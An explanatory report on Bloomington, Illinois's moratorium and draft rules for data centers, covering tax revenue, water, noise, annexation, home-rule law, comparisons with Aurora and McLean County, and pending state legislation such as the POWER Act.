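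Meta's data center in DeKalb brought local taxing bodies about $72 million in its first four years, city manager Bill Nicklas said in IPM News' *DeKalb and Aurora are flush with data center cash*. Capitol News Illinois found $48.5 million in property tax records for 2021 to 2024. The two totals probably cover different years, because Illinois owners pay each year's property tax the following year, and Meta's bill for 2024 alone was $32.1 million. Either total is large compared with the $60 million to $100 million that officials expected over 20 years when the project began.

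About 60 percent of the money goes to schools. The DeKalb district received nearly $32 million in three years, almost enough to pay for a new $34 million elementary school, and residents' share of its budget fell from over half to about 30 percent. Superintendent Billy Hueramo credited the district's progress mostly to careful budgeting but said the new industry had sped it up. DeKalb's city government receives 7 or 8 percent. At that rate, a $32 million tax bill would bring Bloomington about $2.4 million a year, although the shares there would differ. The city would have to supply the water, but school districts would collect most of the money. If the center stayed outside the city limits, the city would get no property tax from it.

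DeKalb achieved this even though local governments gave Meta a large tax abatement. They waived 55 percent of its property tax for 20 years, according to Lincoln Daily News' *State and local tax incentives part of Meta expansion in DeKalb*. Madison County, near St. Louis, by contrast, excluded data centers from its abatement program because developers were already "eager to build them", its board chairman said in St. Louis Public Radio's *Madison County board bars data centers from receiving tax incentives* (2026).

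A data center's total cost is a poor guide to its property tax because much of that cost is servers, and Illinois does not levy property tax on business equipment. WGLT nonetheless compared Joliet's $20 billion campus favorably with Rivian's investment. Oklahoma State University Extension warns that such exemptions can reduce the tax base substantially. Illinois has also exempted qualifying centers from state and local sales tax on equipment for up to 20 years. The conditions include an investment of $250 million and at least 20 full-time jobs, according to the University of Illinois School of Labor and Employment Relations. The Tax Foundation estimated in Fortune (2026) that a $5 billion center could spend more than $1 billion a year on equipment. At the state's basic rate of 6.25 percent, exempting $1 billion in purchases would save the center $62.5 million a year.

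Cities can also tax the electricity that data centers use. Aurora receives about $11,000 a year for each megawatt, or just over $1 million from a 98-megawatt center. Its officials have not committed the money to special projects because they do not know how long the centers will stay or how much power they will use. Their caution seems wise for a city that might otherwise rely on one taxpayer to fund permanent staff.

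Jobs are a weaker argument, except in construction. DeKalb's Meta project employed more than 1,200 construction workers and was to keep 200 people afterward, according to The Center Square's *State and local tax incentives part of Meta expansion in DeKalb*. A supporter quoted in Northern Public Radio's *How data center projects impact Illinois schools* (2026) described the bargain as "construction jobs up front and tax base growth on the back end".

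### The CyrusOne project in Sangamon County

The nearest large example is in Sangamon County, southwest of Bloomington, where CyrusOne plans a $500 million center in Talkington Township. Over four to six years, the company would build six large buildings on about 280 acres of farmland next to a solar farm. It promised about 100 permanent jobs, or about one for every $5 million invested, according to NPR Illinois' *The Sangamon County Board tables vote on a massive data center*.

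Opponents warned of heavy water use. CyrusOne answered that a closed-loop system would limit its water use, and it offered money to dredge Waverly Lake. The answer was incomplete for the reason Rehn gave in Bloomington, because it left out whether the loop would release its heat through dry coolers or a cooling tower. It also included no figure for water use, and the promise to limit it means little without one. Joliet's daily caps would have been a better model.

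The company had a stronger reply on noise. CyrusOne director Bradd Hout told WAND that its Aurora center has 175 to 200 homes within half a mile, while the Sangamon County site has no occupied homes within that distance. But the site has no close neighbors because it is on farmland, and the use of farmland was another objection.

CyrusOne did not ask for a property tax abatement, but resident Jim Applegate still doubted the promised revenue because companies often use depreciation to reduce their taxes. Depreciation lowers income tax, but it lowers property tax only if the assessor agrees that the buildings have lost value. The larger uncertainty is how much of the $500 million is taxable. If half of it were land and buildings, Illinois's usual one-third assessment would give a taxable value of about $83 million. At a combined local rate of 7 percent, that would yield $5.8 million a year.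 This could be a lot of money for rural school districts, even if the project never employed more than 100 people.

The Sangamon County board postponed a decision in March and approved the project on 7 April by 17 votes to 10, with one abstention, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sangamon County, Illinois, Approves $500M Data Center After Heated Debate* (2026). More than 60 people signed up to speak, but a one-hour limit left time for only about a dozen. Elsewhere in the region, Pekin turned down a project in March. The Center Square reported that a volunteer citizens' committee in Macon County concluded that the problems could be "reasonably mitigated" and that the benefits outweighed them, and that protesters shouted at its chairman when he presented the findings. The Sangamon County vote helped draw attention to the issue in Bloomington before the city had held its own forum. Librarian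 Kerrie Parker, who helped organize an information session on data centers that April, told Route Fifty that the turnout surprised her (*As Illinois lawmakers debate POWER Act, concerns about data centers spill*, 2026).

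## October and November 2026: two drafts of the city's rules

At the start of October, city manager Jurgens said Bloomington would publish its draft regulations on 9 October. The Planning Commission would hold hearings on 16 October and 16 November, according to Seils (2026) in *Draft of Bloomington data center regulations to be made public next week*. The city released the draft on schedule, and WGLT published *What's in Bloomington's draft data center regulations* (2026) the same day. Residents had a week to read the draft before the first hearing. The council expected to consider the commission's recommendation on 23 November, shortly before the moratorium expired.

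### The first draft

*Bloomington Proposes New Rules for Data Centers* (Davis, 2026) reports that a data center would count as hyperscale if it occupied at least 10 acres or needed at least 10 megawatts. That is twice the threshold for the moratorium. A 7-megawatt center on six acres, which the moratorium blocks, would not be subject to the strictest of the new rules.

Most developers would reach the power threshold first. The Lisle plan would put 50 megawatts on 18 acres, and at that density a center reaches 10 megawatts on less than four acres. The acreage threshold would mainly apply to campuses that start small, though it would also apply to a 3-megawatt building on a 12-acre lot. A developer could stay under both limits with 9 megawatts on nine acres. If the developer then proposed a second center next door, the outcome would depend on whether the city counted the two together.

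Hyperscale centers would be allowed only in the M-2 General Manufacturing District, and only with a special use permit from the City Council. The permit requirement is probably the largest change from the 2025 standards, which seem to allow data centers by right. Davis says the council would have to consider every data center project, so staff could no longer approve even the smaller ones on their own.

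The M-2 rule also affects land outside the city, where Jurgens expected any large project to start. After annexation, a farm's owner would need manufacturing zoning as well as the permit. The council could stop the project by refusing the annexation, the zoning or the permit.

Buildings and major equipment would have to stand at least 1,000 feet from residential areas and other sensitive locations. Sound from a compact source falls by 20 decibels between 100 and 1,000 feet, so a cooling unit that produces 66 decibels at 100 feet would produce about 46 at 1,000 feet. A square building of 250,000 square feet covers less than six acres, but the rule would require about 118 acres around it to be free of homes. The developer wouldn't have to own all of that land.

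The draft also called for limits on noise, vibration, water use and generator operation, though Davis gives no figures for them. Developers would have to pay for independent studies of a project's environmental effects, energy and water demand, and infrastructure needs. Independent studies matter because the early figures towns get, such as Joliet's 120,000 gallons a day, usually come from the company.

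Two kinds of contract would accompany the permit. A development agreement settles matters such as who builds and pays for roads and water mains. A community benefit agreement, which the draft required only for hyperscale centers, commits the developer to provide something of benefit to the area, often money. Both let the city ask for things that a zoning code can't easily specify in advance. They also leave part of the decision to negotiation, so a resident reading the draft could not tell how much money a community benefit agreement would bring.

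After opening, a data center would be subject to annual reporting and compliance monitoring. Its developer would also need a plan for closing and decommissioning it, which would fill one of the gaps in the 2025 rules. A plan alone may not be enough, since an owner who abandons a data center may be bankrupt. Cities can require a bond or other security to pay for the demolition.

The penalties were the weakest part of the first draft. *Penalties in Bloomington's draft data center regulations follow current city zoning rules* (Seils, 2026) reports that the city proposed no new fines or fees and would have applied its ordinary zoning penalties. The city could also revoke a hyperscale center's special use permit. But a city would hesitate to impose such a severe penalty over a few decibels of excess noise when the center pays millions of dollars in school taxes, and the owner would know that.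 Adam Zellner, the energy consultant on the August panel, had advised the city to write consequences for violations into its standards, but the first draft largely kept the existing ones.

### Aurora's rules

In May, council member Abby Scott had named Aurora and McLean County as models, and Davis reported that Bloomington had studied both. Aurora began a 180-day pause on new data centers and warehouses on 25 September 2025. The officials in charge of development, zoning and sustainability worked with the city's lawyer and had three months to report their findings. Aurora's council adopted the rules on 25 March 2026, according to the City of Aurora.

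At first, Bloomington moved about as fast as Aurora. Bloomington published its first draft on day 136 of its moratorium, and Aurora was revising its proposals on day 145 of its own. But Aurora adopted its rules about five weeks after that revision, while Bloomington's second draft, on day 168, still had open questions. Aurora's pause was also less strict, because developers could ask the city to process a new application conditionally or appeal on grounds of hardship.

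Like Bloomington's first draft, Aurora's adopted rules require a public hearing, a council vote, studies before approval and annual reports afterward. Aurora's February proposals, set out in the City of Aurora's *Zoning*, give examples of the numerical limits Bloomington might set. The table marks figures from those proposals, because the final text may differ.

| Subject | Bloomington, 2025 code | Bloomington, first draft | Aurora, 2026 |
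|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Staff review of the site plan | Council permit for hyperscale centers | Public hearing and council vote for every new center |
| Distance from homes | No minimum | 1,000 feet for buildings and major equipment | 1,000 feet for generators and ground-level chillers, 1,500 for rooftop chillers (proposed) |
| Noise at the property line | 50 decibels, low frequencies only | Limits on noise and vibration | 56 decibels by day, 46 at night |
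| Water | No rule | Limits on use and an independent study | Limits on use, a study and no evaporative cooling |
| Generator tests | No rule | Limits on operation | Two at a time, weekdays from 9 to 5 (hours proposed) |
| Closure | No rule | Decommissioning plan | Removal of disused equipment (proposed) |

Bloomington's 1,000-foot requirement is strict compared with the standards Aurora collected. Yorkville, another Illinois city, requires 500 feet, and Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere, requires 200. Bloomington's draft is also broader than Aurora's proposal because it applies to the buildings as well as the noisy machines. However, Aurora proposed 1,500 feet for rooftop chillers. The extra distance seems sensible because barriers do little to block noise from machines mounted high up.

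The noise limit is harder to copy. Illinois already regulates noise in nine frequency bands, which Aurora's staff considered difficult to measure. They proposed a simpler trigger of 59 decibels by day and 49 at night, measured at property lines within 1,500 feet of homes. If a data center's noise reached that level, its owner would have to supply monitoring reports and an independent engineer's study within 30 days of a request. Aurora's final figures are 3 decibels lower, which is half the sound power.

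The February proposal used A-weighted decibels, a scale that discounts low frequencies roughly as human hearing does. On that scale, a steady 65-decibel hum at 63 hertz registers as about 39 decibels, well below the night trigger. The Daily Herald reported that such a hum is among the complaints of the CyrusOne center's neighbors. The state test can detect it because it measures frequency bands separately, so a city that adopts Aurora's simple number should also keep the state test. Bloomington's new rule would also need to define low-frequency noise, which the 2025 code does not do.

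Aurora first proposed banning evaporative chillers that use drinking water. Aurora's summary of the adopted rules lists evaporative cooling as prohibited, without limiting the ban to drinking water. The difference could matter in Bloomington, because a ban limited to drinking water would protect the lakes and still let a data center use treated wastewater.

Aurora's February proposal also set efficiency standards. A center could use no more than 0.2 liters of water for each kilowatt-hour its servers consumed, and its total electricity use could not exceed 1.2 times what the servers used. The electricity limit restrains cooling systems that save water by using a lot more power, which developers might favor if a city capped only water. Capping only electricity might push them toward cooling towers, which use more water.

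Aurora's grid rules require each new or enlarged data center to have either on-site renewable generation that can cover 25 percent of its peak load or on-site storage that can carry half the load for 15 minutes. This choice strongly favors batteries, because solar panels need far more land. Developers who cannot do either on site have another way to comply.

### McLean County's rules

The county started with a different approach, organizing its zoning language around the documents that developers would have to supply. Lea Cline, who chairs the county board's Land Use and Transportation Committee, presented the language in March 2026. According to WGLT (2026), Cline said that data centers vary too much to define easily and that fixed specifications could go out of date faster than officials could revise them. As examples of small data centers, Cline mentioned two modular facilities in Bloomington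 that residents probably pass without noticing.

Such rules adapt well to new technology, but they give neighbors less certainty. A developer can file a thorough study that predicts unpleasant noise levels, and someone must still decide whether those levels are acceptable.

By mid-May, the county limited data centers to manufacturing districts, as WGLT (2026) noted in its report on the coming moratorium. The state legislature had still not passed its own rules, so Cline drafted stricter county rules, which the committee endorsed unanimously, according to WGLT's *McLean County proposes stricter guidelines for data centers* (2026). Phil Dick, the county's director of building and zoning, said his staff had examined several other counties' rules and "ours is more restrictive than any of theirs."

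Residents who spoke at the county's meeting in early June supported the changes. One of them, Ruth Burke, had warned Bloomington's council about data centers in May. She feared diesel fumes and dry wells, and said that "these guardrails protect me — and all of you," according to WGLT (2026). WGLT reported that the board approved the rules on 11 June without discussion, as part of a package of routine items.

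Bloomington has a reason to keep its rules about as strict as the county's. A developer with land just outside the city can stay under county zoning or ask Bloomington to annex the land. If the city's rules were much weaker, the developer could use annexation to escape the county's. If they were much stricter, the developer would have a reason to stay outside and get water elsewhere, leaving Bloomington with the noise and traffic but no permit it could revoke. Both the city and the county require manufacturing zoning, at least for large centers, which removes one reason to choose one over the other.

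The city's first draft took an approach between those of its two models. It set fixed thresholds and distances, as Aurora did, but relied on studies and negotiated agreements for much of the rest.

### The hearing of 16 October

At least 42 people commented at the Planning Commission's special hearing, held on a Friday at 4 p.m. in the Bloomington Center for the Performing Arts. WGLT counted fewer speakers at each of the spring sessions, although its count for the May forum covered only the afternoon. The crowd called for stricter limits and a ban on data centers (Denison, 2026, *Crowd calls for stricter limits, ban on data centers*). Unlike in August, residents could address officials directly.

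The city could meet the demand for stricter limits by changing numbers in the draft, but moving equipment another 500 feet from homes would not satisfy people who wanted a ban. Whether Illinois law would allow a full ban was a separate question.

In practice, the gap between the draft and a ban may be narrower. If the M-2 district has no site that is large enough and 1,000 feet from any home, the draft already amounts to a ban on hyperscale centers within the present city limits. Opponents could reasonably worry that the draft still gives a developer a path, through annexation and a special use permit, and that a future council might be friendlier. But a future council could also repeal a ban, so a ban would mostly add one more public step before an approval.

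Supporters of strict rules also had a reason to want them finished quickly, because the 2025 standards would apply again if the moratorium lapsed. A resident who thought the draft too weak might still prefer it to those standards.

### The second draft

The city published an amended draft on Tuesday, 10 November, before the second hearing on 16 November. *Second draft of Bloomington data center rules include NDA ban* (Seils, 2026) reports that the draft would ban nondisclosure agreements for all projects, change the requirements for onsite energy storage, specify water restrictions for droughts and raise fines. At least three of those changes respond to the calls for stricter limits. Seils reported after the hearing that most speakers still preferred a ban on hyperscale centers, which the draft did not include.

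#### Nondisclosure agreements

According to Davis, the first draft already banned NDAs. The words "all projects" probably mean that the earlier ban covered only some projects, perhaps the hyperscale ones, and that the city then broadened it. Without the broader ban, a developer could negotiate a 9-megawatt center in secret and reveal plans to enlarge it after construction began.

An NDA ban prevents officials from promising secrecy, but it doesn't require them to announce each inquiry. Jurgens named no companies at the May forum, and the ban would probably not have changed that. A city rule also wouldn't ordinarily stop a developer from signing a confidential option to buy a farm or discussing power supply privately with a utility. To learn about projects early, residents would need another rule requiring the city to disclose serious inquiries by a certain stage.

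#### Energy storage

Seils says the storage requirements changed, so the first draft evidently had some. The right battery size depends on what the city wants the batteries to do. Fifteen minutes of storage, as in Aurora, is enough to cover a brief disturbance or give diesel generators time to start, but it would not replace the generators in a long power failure. It would also do little to lower electricity bills, because high demand on a summer evening lasts for hours.

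Longer-duration storage could reduce diesel use and peak demand, but it costs more and takes up space. Large batteries also carry a fire risk, which the 1,000-foot calculation would have to include along with the generators and chillers.

#### Water in a drought

A written water restriction for data centers would be firmer than the voluntary request the city made of everyone early in 2026, and developers would know before construction that their supply could shrink. Operators would need that warning because they cannot easily cut the water to a cooling tower on a hot day without switching to another cooling method or running fewer servers.

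But the size of the normal allowance matters more than the drought cut. A 10 percent cut at a center that evaporates 960,000 gallons a day would save 96,000 gallons and leave the city supplying the other 864,000. If the same center used dry cooling, the city would hardly need to restrict it. A useful rule would limit a center's water use in ordinary years and require it to have a way of operating on much less in a drought.

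#### Fines

The tougher fines replaced the first draft's ordinary zoning penalties. Fines work better than revocation for small or repeated violations because the city can use them without closing the business, but they must be large enough for the company to notice. A 20-megawatt center at full load uses 175,200 megawatt-hours a year, which costs about $10.5 million at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. A fine of $1,000 for every day of the year would add $365,000, or 3.5 percent, which an owner might reasonably pay to keep noisy chillers.

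Aurora proposed to have developers accept high fines in their development agreements. Bloomington could do the same, since its draft also calls for such agreements. Developers would then agree to the amount before they built anything.

#### What remained open

The city published the second draft with some points still undecided. Seils reported that the commission was already due to vote on 16 November on extending the moratorium by six months. With so little time left, the city had become much more likely to extend the moratorium for some period than to adopt finished rules.

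### A 20-megawatt project under the second draft

Suppose a developer wants to build a 20-megawatt data center on 15 acres of farmland just outside Bloomington and needs city water. At the Lisle plan's ratio of power to floor area, the building would cover about 103,000 square feet, or 2.4 acres. The project would exceed both thresholds in the October draft, so it would count as hyperscale if the city kept them.

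The developer would first have to persuade the council to annex the land and zone it M-2. A survey would then have to show that no home or other sensitive location lay within 1,000 feet of the building or its major equipment. That would require at least 104 acres without homes around a 15-acre site. One farmhouse across the road could stop the project unless the developer bought the house.

The water study would probably be the hardest to pass. Removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 192,000 gallons a day, almost a tenth of the city's margin of 2 million gallons. Under the limits Aurora proposed, the servers could draw about 16.7 of the 20 megawatts, and the center could use only about 21,000 gallons a day. A developer who planned for dry cooling could show similarly low water use, and a drought rule would have little effect on the center. With cooling towers, the developer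 would have to rely on the city's old estimate of the lakes' safe yield, which can't be improved by rewording the draft.

An energy study would have to show where the 20 megawatts would come from and what the utility would have to build. The storage requirement might be modest, since Aurora's formula would call for a battery that can deliver 10 megawatts for 15 minutes, or 2.5 megawatt-hours. Aurora's alternative, a renewable energy option, would require 5 megawatts of solar panels. At roughly six acres per megawatt, they would need twice as much land as the whole site. The study could estimate the effect on other customers' bills, but the city doesn't set electricity rates and could not promise residents that the developer would pay the full cost.

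Backup generators would raise a smaller question about noise. With ten generators, testing all of them together would be about 7 decibels louder than testing two at a time, but testing in pairs would take five times as long. Neighbors might disagree about which is worse. A rule that limits the number of generators tested at once, but not the hours of testing, would address only the loudness.

The developer would then negotiate the development and community benefit agreements, and the price of the community benefit agreement would not be fixed in advance. Even if every study came out well, the council would still have to vote on the permit. This uncertainty comes from giving the council discretion, which many residents would consider a good thing. But for a company deciding whether to spend a few million dollars on engineering and land options, the uncertainty is a reason to look at another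 town or propose something smaller.

A 9-megawatt center on nine acres would fall below both hyperscale thresholds. The council would still have to consider the project, and the developer could not ask for an NDA, but Davis lists the 1,000-foot distance and the strict limits on water and generators among the requirements for hyperscale centers. With evaporative cooling, the center could use 86,400 gallons a day, four times what the 20-megawatt project could use under Aurora's proposed cap. A water limit on every data center would therefore protect the lakes better than one that begins at 10 megawatts.

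## What the city may decide and what the state may change

Illinois cities get most of their zoning power from one section of the state's Municipal Code. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *65 ILCS 5/11-13-1*, a city may divide its land into districts, decide where particular industries can locate, and prohibit uses "incompatible with the character of such districts". The section does not mention moratoriums, so a city with only the listed powers would have to argue that the power to write zoning rules includes the power to stop taking applications while it writes them.

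Bloomington has a firmer basis for its pause because it has home rule. Municipalities without home rule have only the powers that state law grants them and a few that the constitution grants, according to Counsel Stack's *Illinois Constitution*. A home rule city may exercise "any power" that pertains to its government and affairs, including the power to regulate for public health, safety and welfare, under the text in 50 Constitutions' *Powers of Home Rule Units*. Every municipality with more than 25,000 people has home rule unless its voters give it up, and Bloomington, which is more than three times that size, has kept it. McLean County does not have home rule because Cook is the only county that does, according to Illinois Realtors' *Home Rule Communities in Illinois* (2024).

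The legislature can take such powers back, but since 1977 Illinois law has required specific language before a new statute can limit home rule. In the zoning statute, for example, lawmakers barred cities from prohibiting political yard signs on residential property and labeled that rule a "denial and limitation" of home rule powers. A state law on data centers without such language would probably leave Bloomington free to follow its own procedures.

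### Land just outside the city

Mattoon's moratorium extends 1.5 miles beyond the city limits. The zoning statute allows this only where the county has not adopted zoning, and McLean County, which includes Bloomington, has. Bloomington's zoning, including its moratorium, therefore applies only within the city limits. An Illinois appellate court applied the rule strictly in the 1970s, ruling against a city that had zoned its outskirts nine months before the county adopted zoning.

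The Illinois Supreme Court held in *City of Carbondale v. Van Natta* (1975) that home rule alone does not let a city zone outside its borders. The statute mentions agreements that allow such zoning with the county's consent, but only for cities of more than 112,000 people.

Bloomington can still make it harder to build a data center just outside the city. If the city files a written protest against a county rezoning within 1.5 miles of its limits, the county board needs a three-quarters vote to approve it. WGLT reported in March that the county allows data centers only in its M1 and M2 zones and has little land in either, so a developer would probably need a rezoning. A protest would matter only if more than a quarter of the board had doubts about the project. That seems likely, since Lea Cline, who chairs the county's land use committee, said she had not spoken to a board member who was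 "in any way enthusiastic about a data center".

The city's comprehensive plan can cover the same 1.5 miles and include reasonable requirements for streets and other improvements, according to a 2005 text of the Municipal Code on Justia. The plan could help the city influence where trucks enter a site, but it could not keep a data center off the land.

### Would a ban be lawful?

Residents had been asking the city about an outright ban since at least July, when city manager Jurgens told the council that staff were also looking at the legal side of the idea. Mayor Brady called a ban "an unknown variable" and told WGLT that he did not know how clear the city's lawyers could make the matter without state legislation.

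Officials elsewhere were more definite. Cline said McLean County would lose a legal battle over a blanket ban, because a county cannot use zoning to exclude a legal industry entirely. Champaign County officials warned that a ban could lead a developer to sue, according to IPM Newsroom's *Champaign County officials say they can’t ban data centers* (2026). But neither county has home rule, so their answers do not settle the question for Bloomington. Aurora's advice is more relevant because it is a home rule city. The City of Aurora's *Data Centers*, a set of answers for residents, says that cities in most cases "cannot simply prohibit specific property use" and have to rely on districts, permits and standards.

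Aurora's answer cites no case. If a developer sued over a particular site, an Illinois court would probably start with the factors in *La Salle National Bank v. County of Cook* (1957). They include how nearby land is used and zoned, how much the restriction lowers the property's value, and whether the public gains enough to justify that loss. *Sinclair Pipe Line Co. v. Village of Richton Park* (1960) added the community's need for the proposed use and how carefully the community had planned. These factors don't make every ban unlawful, but they do make a ban risky on a large industrial site far from homes, where a court might see little public benefit in keeping a data center out.

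In November, Seils heard most speakers ask for a ban on hyperscale projects, which would also be narrower than a ban on all data centers. Bloomington already has smaller centers, so the city could defend this ban as a limit on size, much like its limits on building height. A developer would answer that a hyperscale campus is a different business from a small server building, and that a size limit excludes that business completely. The city's own drafts would help the developer. They propose allowing hyperscale centers in the M-2 manufacturing district, so the city would have trouble arguing that the use is incompatible with every district.

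Refusing a permit for one project is legally safer than banning all data centers. The council could cite that project's water study or its distance from homes, and the developer would have to show that the decision was arbitrary. Cline similarly said that the county could not ban data centers but could reject a proposal that failed to meet its requirements.

### A pause of 30 months

The council's extension brings the pause to 30 months. If the two-year extension began when the first six months ended, the pause will expire in late November 2028.

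Courts generally expect a moratorium to last for a limited period while a city actively studies and adopts new rules, according to the City of Aurora. Aurora's staff preferred not to extend that city's moratorium, because during an extension a project could win a hardship exception and go ahead under the old warehouse rules. News reports mention no hardship provision in Bloomington's pause. Without such a provision, a project cannot get an exception that way, but an owner with a serious complaint can only go to court.

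The leading federal case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Two moratoriums had halted construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, and landowners argued that the government automatically owed them compensation for a temporary taking of their property. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and said courts should weigh the circumstances of each case, though the majority added that a moratorium longer than a year may deserve special skepticism.

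Bloomington's 30-month moratorium is nearly as long as Tahoe's 32-month one, but it burdens owners much less. The Tahoe landowners could build almost nothing, while a Bloomington owner who cannot apply for a large data center can still farm the land or build a warehouse on it. The city's main risk is probably inaction. A court would more easily accept two more years if the city used them to complete a water study and finish the ordinance than if it left the November draft unchanged until 2028. Mattoon's pause seems more vulnerable to such a challenge because it renews every year until its council acts to end it.

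A lawsuit can end a moratorium before any court rules on it. Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after a developer sued in federal court, and replaced it with a formal approval process, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). The developer sought compensation for a taking and argued that Texas counties have no power to adopt a moratorium. That argument would be weak against an Illinois home rule city. But a developer could bring the compensation claim anywhere, and a small government may decide that defending itself costs too much even if it expects to win.

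### House Bill 5755: a vote on each project

State Rep. Jed Davis, a Republican from Yorkville, introduced House Bill 5755 on 5 May 2026. His city had approved three data center campuses totaling 39 buildings despite hours of objections. Davis polled residents of the local school district and found almost 90 percent opposed, according to Shaw Local's *State Rep. Davis of Yorkville says local residents should decide data centers* (2026).

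The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5755* (2026) would add a section on data centers to the zoning part of the Municipal Code. It would cover any facility with a combined connected load of at least 5 megawatts, and any center that qualifies for the state's data center incentives, whatever its load. Bloomington's pause applies only above 5 megawatts, so a center designed for exactly 5 megawatts would be subject to the bill but not the pause.

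A city would have to hold at least one public hearing within 60 days of receiving an application. Interested parties could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, which would have changed Bloomington's August forum considerably. The city would also have to publish the number of signatures needed to force a referendum, which is 15 percent of the votes cast in the city at the last general election. If 30,000 people had voted, opponents would need 4,500 signatures in 60 days.

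Under the bill, a successful petition would put the project on the ballot at a regularly scheduled election. The city could not approve the project if a majority voted no, but it could still reject the project if a majority voted yes.

The city would mainly lose the ability to approve a contested project quickly. It would have to wait the 60 days even if no one filed a petition. A petition could make the wait much longer, because Illinois holds no regular elections between April of an odd-numbered year and the following March. If opponents filed a petition in May 2027, the developer would wait about ten months for a vote.

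Davis wanted residents to have the final say, but gaps in the bill would leave some of them without it. The bill applies to municipalities, so a project on unincorporated land would face no referendum, and a developer worried about losing a referendum would have another reason to avoid annexation. It covers applications for "siting approval" or a special use permit, and a developer in Bloomington could argue that staff review of a site plan under the 2025 standards is neither. The bill also has no language limiting home rule, so Bloomington might be able to adopt a different procedure.

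House Bill 5755 had not advanced by early June. The negotiations in the autumn veto session centered on other proposals, and the bill will expire unless the legislature passes it before a new General Assembly takes office in January 2027. Davis hoped his colleagues would use the idea in a larger bill. He argued that giving local communities a say could attract Republican votes, but that unfunded state mandates would lose them.

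### Senate Bill 4206: control over the edge of the city

A bill from state Sen. Darby Hills, a Republican from Barrington Hills, could matter more for the land that started Bloomington's debate. Her bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB4206* (2026), would let a city regulate where data centers go inside its zoning jurisdiction and within 1.5 miles of it. Counties would control siting only beyond that distance. Bloomington could then apply its own rules to a site next to the city without annexing it.

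The bill would also prevent a county or city from allowing a data center within 3 miles of another municipality unless that municipality consented in writing. This would give Bloomington a veto over projects well beyond its 1.5-mile zone. But Bloomington and Normal share a border, so each would gain a veto over much of the other's land. The bill sets no minimum size for a data center, so Normal could veto even a small server building in Bloomington.

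The effect on McLean County's new rules is less clear. The bill lets county zoning provisions on data centers stay in effect if they predate the law. A developer near Bloomington might therefore have to satisfy both governments, or might sue to determine which one has authority.

Shaw Local's *Illinois data center fight escalates as state regulation fails* (2026) describes a proposal from Hills with terms similar to those of Senate Bill 1050. Hills also asked for a one-year statewide moratorium. Ben Benson, the city administrator of Lockport, welcomed more local tools but thought the state was missing the point, since the industry "needs to be regulated much like a utility." His objection applies especially to electricity, because even if Bloomington controlled all the land within 3 miles, it would have no say over how Ameren Illinois divides the cost of a new power line.

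Some lawmakers who wanted local control feared instead that the state would take it away. Illinois has limited local governments' power to reject wind and solar farms. State Rep. CD Davidsmeyer, who proposed his own bill to give local governments more say over data center locations, warned against repeating that mistake, according to WLDS's *CD Doesn’t Think Data Center Legislation Comes this Week* (2026). State Sen. Chris Balkema, whose district includes a large rural area north of Bloomington-Normal, wanted local governments to keep complete zoning control but thought the state should look into environmental rules (NPR Illinois, *Illinois lawmakers look to regulate data centers*, 2026). Brady also preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

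### The POWER Act

The POWER Act deals with the electricity costs that a city cannot control. Lawmakers filed it as House Bill 5513 and Senate Bill 4016 in February 2026. It would require data centers to supply and pay for their own renewable energy, according to CBS News' *Lawmakers, stakeholders are ready for summer of data center negotiations*. It would also require data centers to meet strict energy codes, and require assessments of how they affect the utility bills of homes and small businesses.

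The bill's main water requirement is to track use and report it periodically. Reporting would let Bloomington check a developer's promises, but it would not save water in a drought. Governor JB Pritzker wanted data centers to bring "their own closed-loop water systems" (Miller, 2026, *Coverage roundup*). That requirement alone would not rule out cooling towers.

Other duties overlap with Bloomington's drafts. The bill would ban nondisclosure agreements between developers and municipalities, require community benefit agreements, and create a compensation fund for residents and small businesses that a data center harms. By November, supporters were also describing limits on noise and diesel generators, according to NPR Illinois' *'Time is up'* (2026). WGLT reported in July that the bill does not appear to address local bans, so passing it would not necessarily answer the question that Brady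 hoped the state would settle.

The spring session ended on 31 May without a vote on the bill. Rep. Carol Ammons, one of its sponsors, wanted at least one more hearing, according to Shaw Local's *POWER Act data center regulation won’t move forward this spring* (2026). Speaker Emanuel Welch said support in the House Democratic caucus for a late attempt to pause data center tax incentives "wasn't even close" to enough. Pritzker then paused new incentive agreements himself, starting on 1 July. From 2020 to 2024, the state had promised 27 data centers about $983 million in lifetime tax benefits.

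The bill's supporters included the Citizens Utility Board, Aurora's mayor, and the Illinois Clean Jobs Coalition, which represents environmental and community groups. The data center industry and organized labor spent the summer negotiating the terms of regulation rather than rejecting it outright. The energy provisions were the most difficult part of the negotiations.

Hundreds of supporters rallied at the Capitol on 18 November, during the first week of the veto session, but the talks broke down in the second week. When reporters asked House Majority Leader Robyn Gabel, the bill's lead House sponsor, what remained unresolved, she said "everything", according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). The disputes included water reporting, community benefit agreements and an issue that would matter a lot to neighbors, whether data centers could run backup diesel generators around the clock.

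On the evening of 1 December, Sen. Ram Villivalam, the lead Senate sponsor, filed a 48-page proposal, compared with 638 pages for the POWER Act. It focused on community benefit agreements and annual payments to towns that host data centers. Each community would set its own payment based on electricity use and the effect on local infrastructure. State agencies would study energy and water use and propose solutions later. Brad Tietz of the Data Center Coalition, who had been on Bloomington's August panel, said the industry already made such payments. Pritzker's office said the proposal did not match the governor's principles. There was also too little time left for it to pass both chambers, because the state constitution requires three days in each.

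Environmental groups responded by calling for a statewide moratorium until lawmakers passed comprehensive rules, and Rep. Laura Faver Dias introduced a bill for one. Industry and labor representatives said a moratorium would send investment to states with weaker protections. The veto session ended on 3 December without lawmakers passing the POWER Act. According to Gopal (2026), in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, negotiators hoped to have new language by 18 December, but the talks had stalled, and the lame duck session in January 2027 was the last chance to pass the act. After that, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new General Assembly.

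Local governments cannot know whether to wait for the state to act. Officials in Tazewell County, which planned a nine-month pause, recognized that the POWER Act could change the timing and content of their rules. Board member Eric Stahl still wanted an ordinance by February because "we don't want the state to think we're dragging our feet", according to Northern Public Radio's *Tazewell County data center moratorium approval nears the finish line*. Bloomington could likewise finish its rules on distance and noise now and revise the energy section later, since the state was most likely to change that section.

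### If the pause ended before the city had rules

Suppose the pause expires in November 2028, the city has adopted no new rules, and a developer applies the next day to build a 20-megawatt data center. The site is a square 15-acre lot inside the city, and the existing code allows data centers there.

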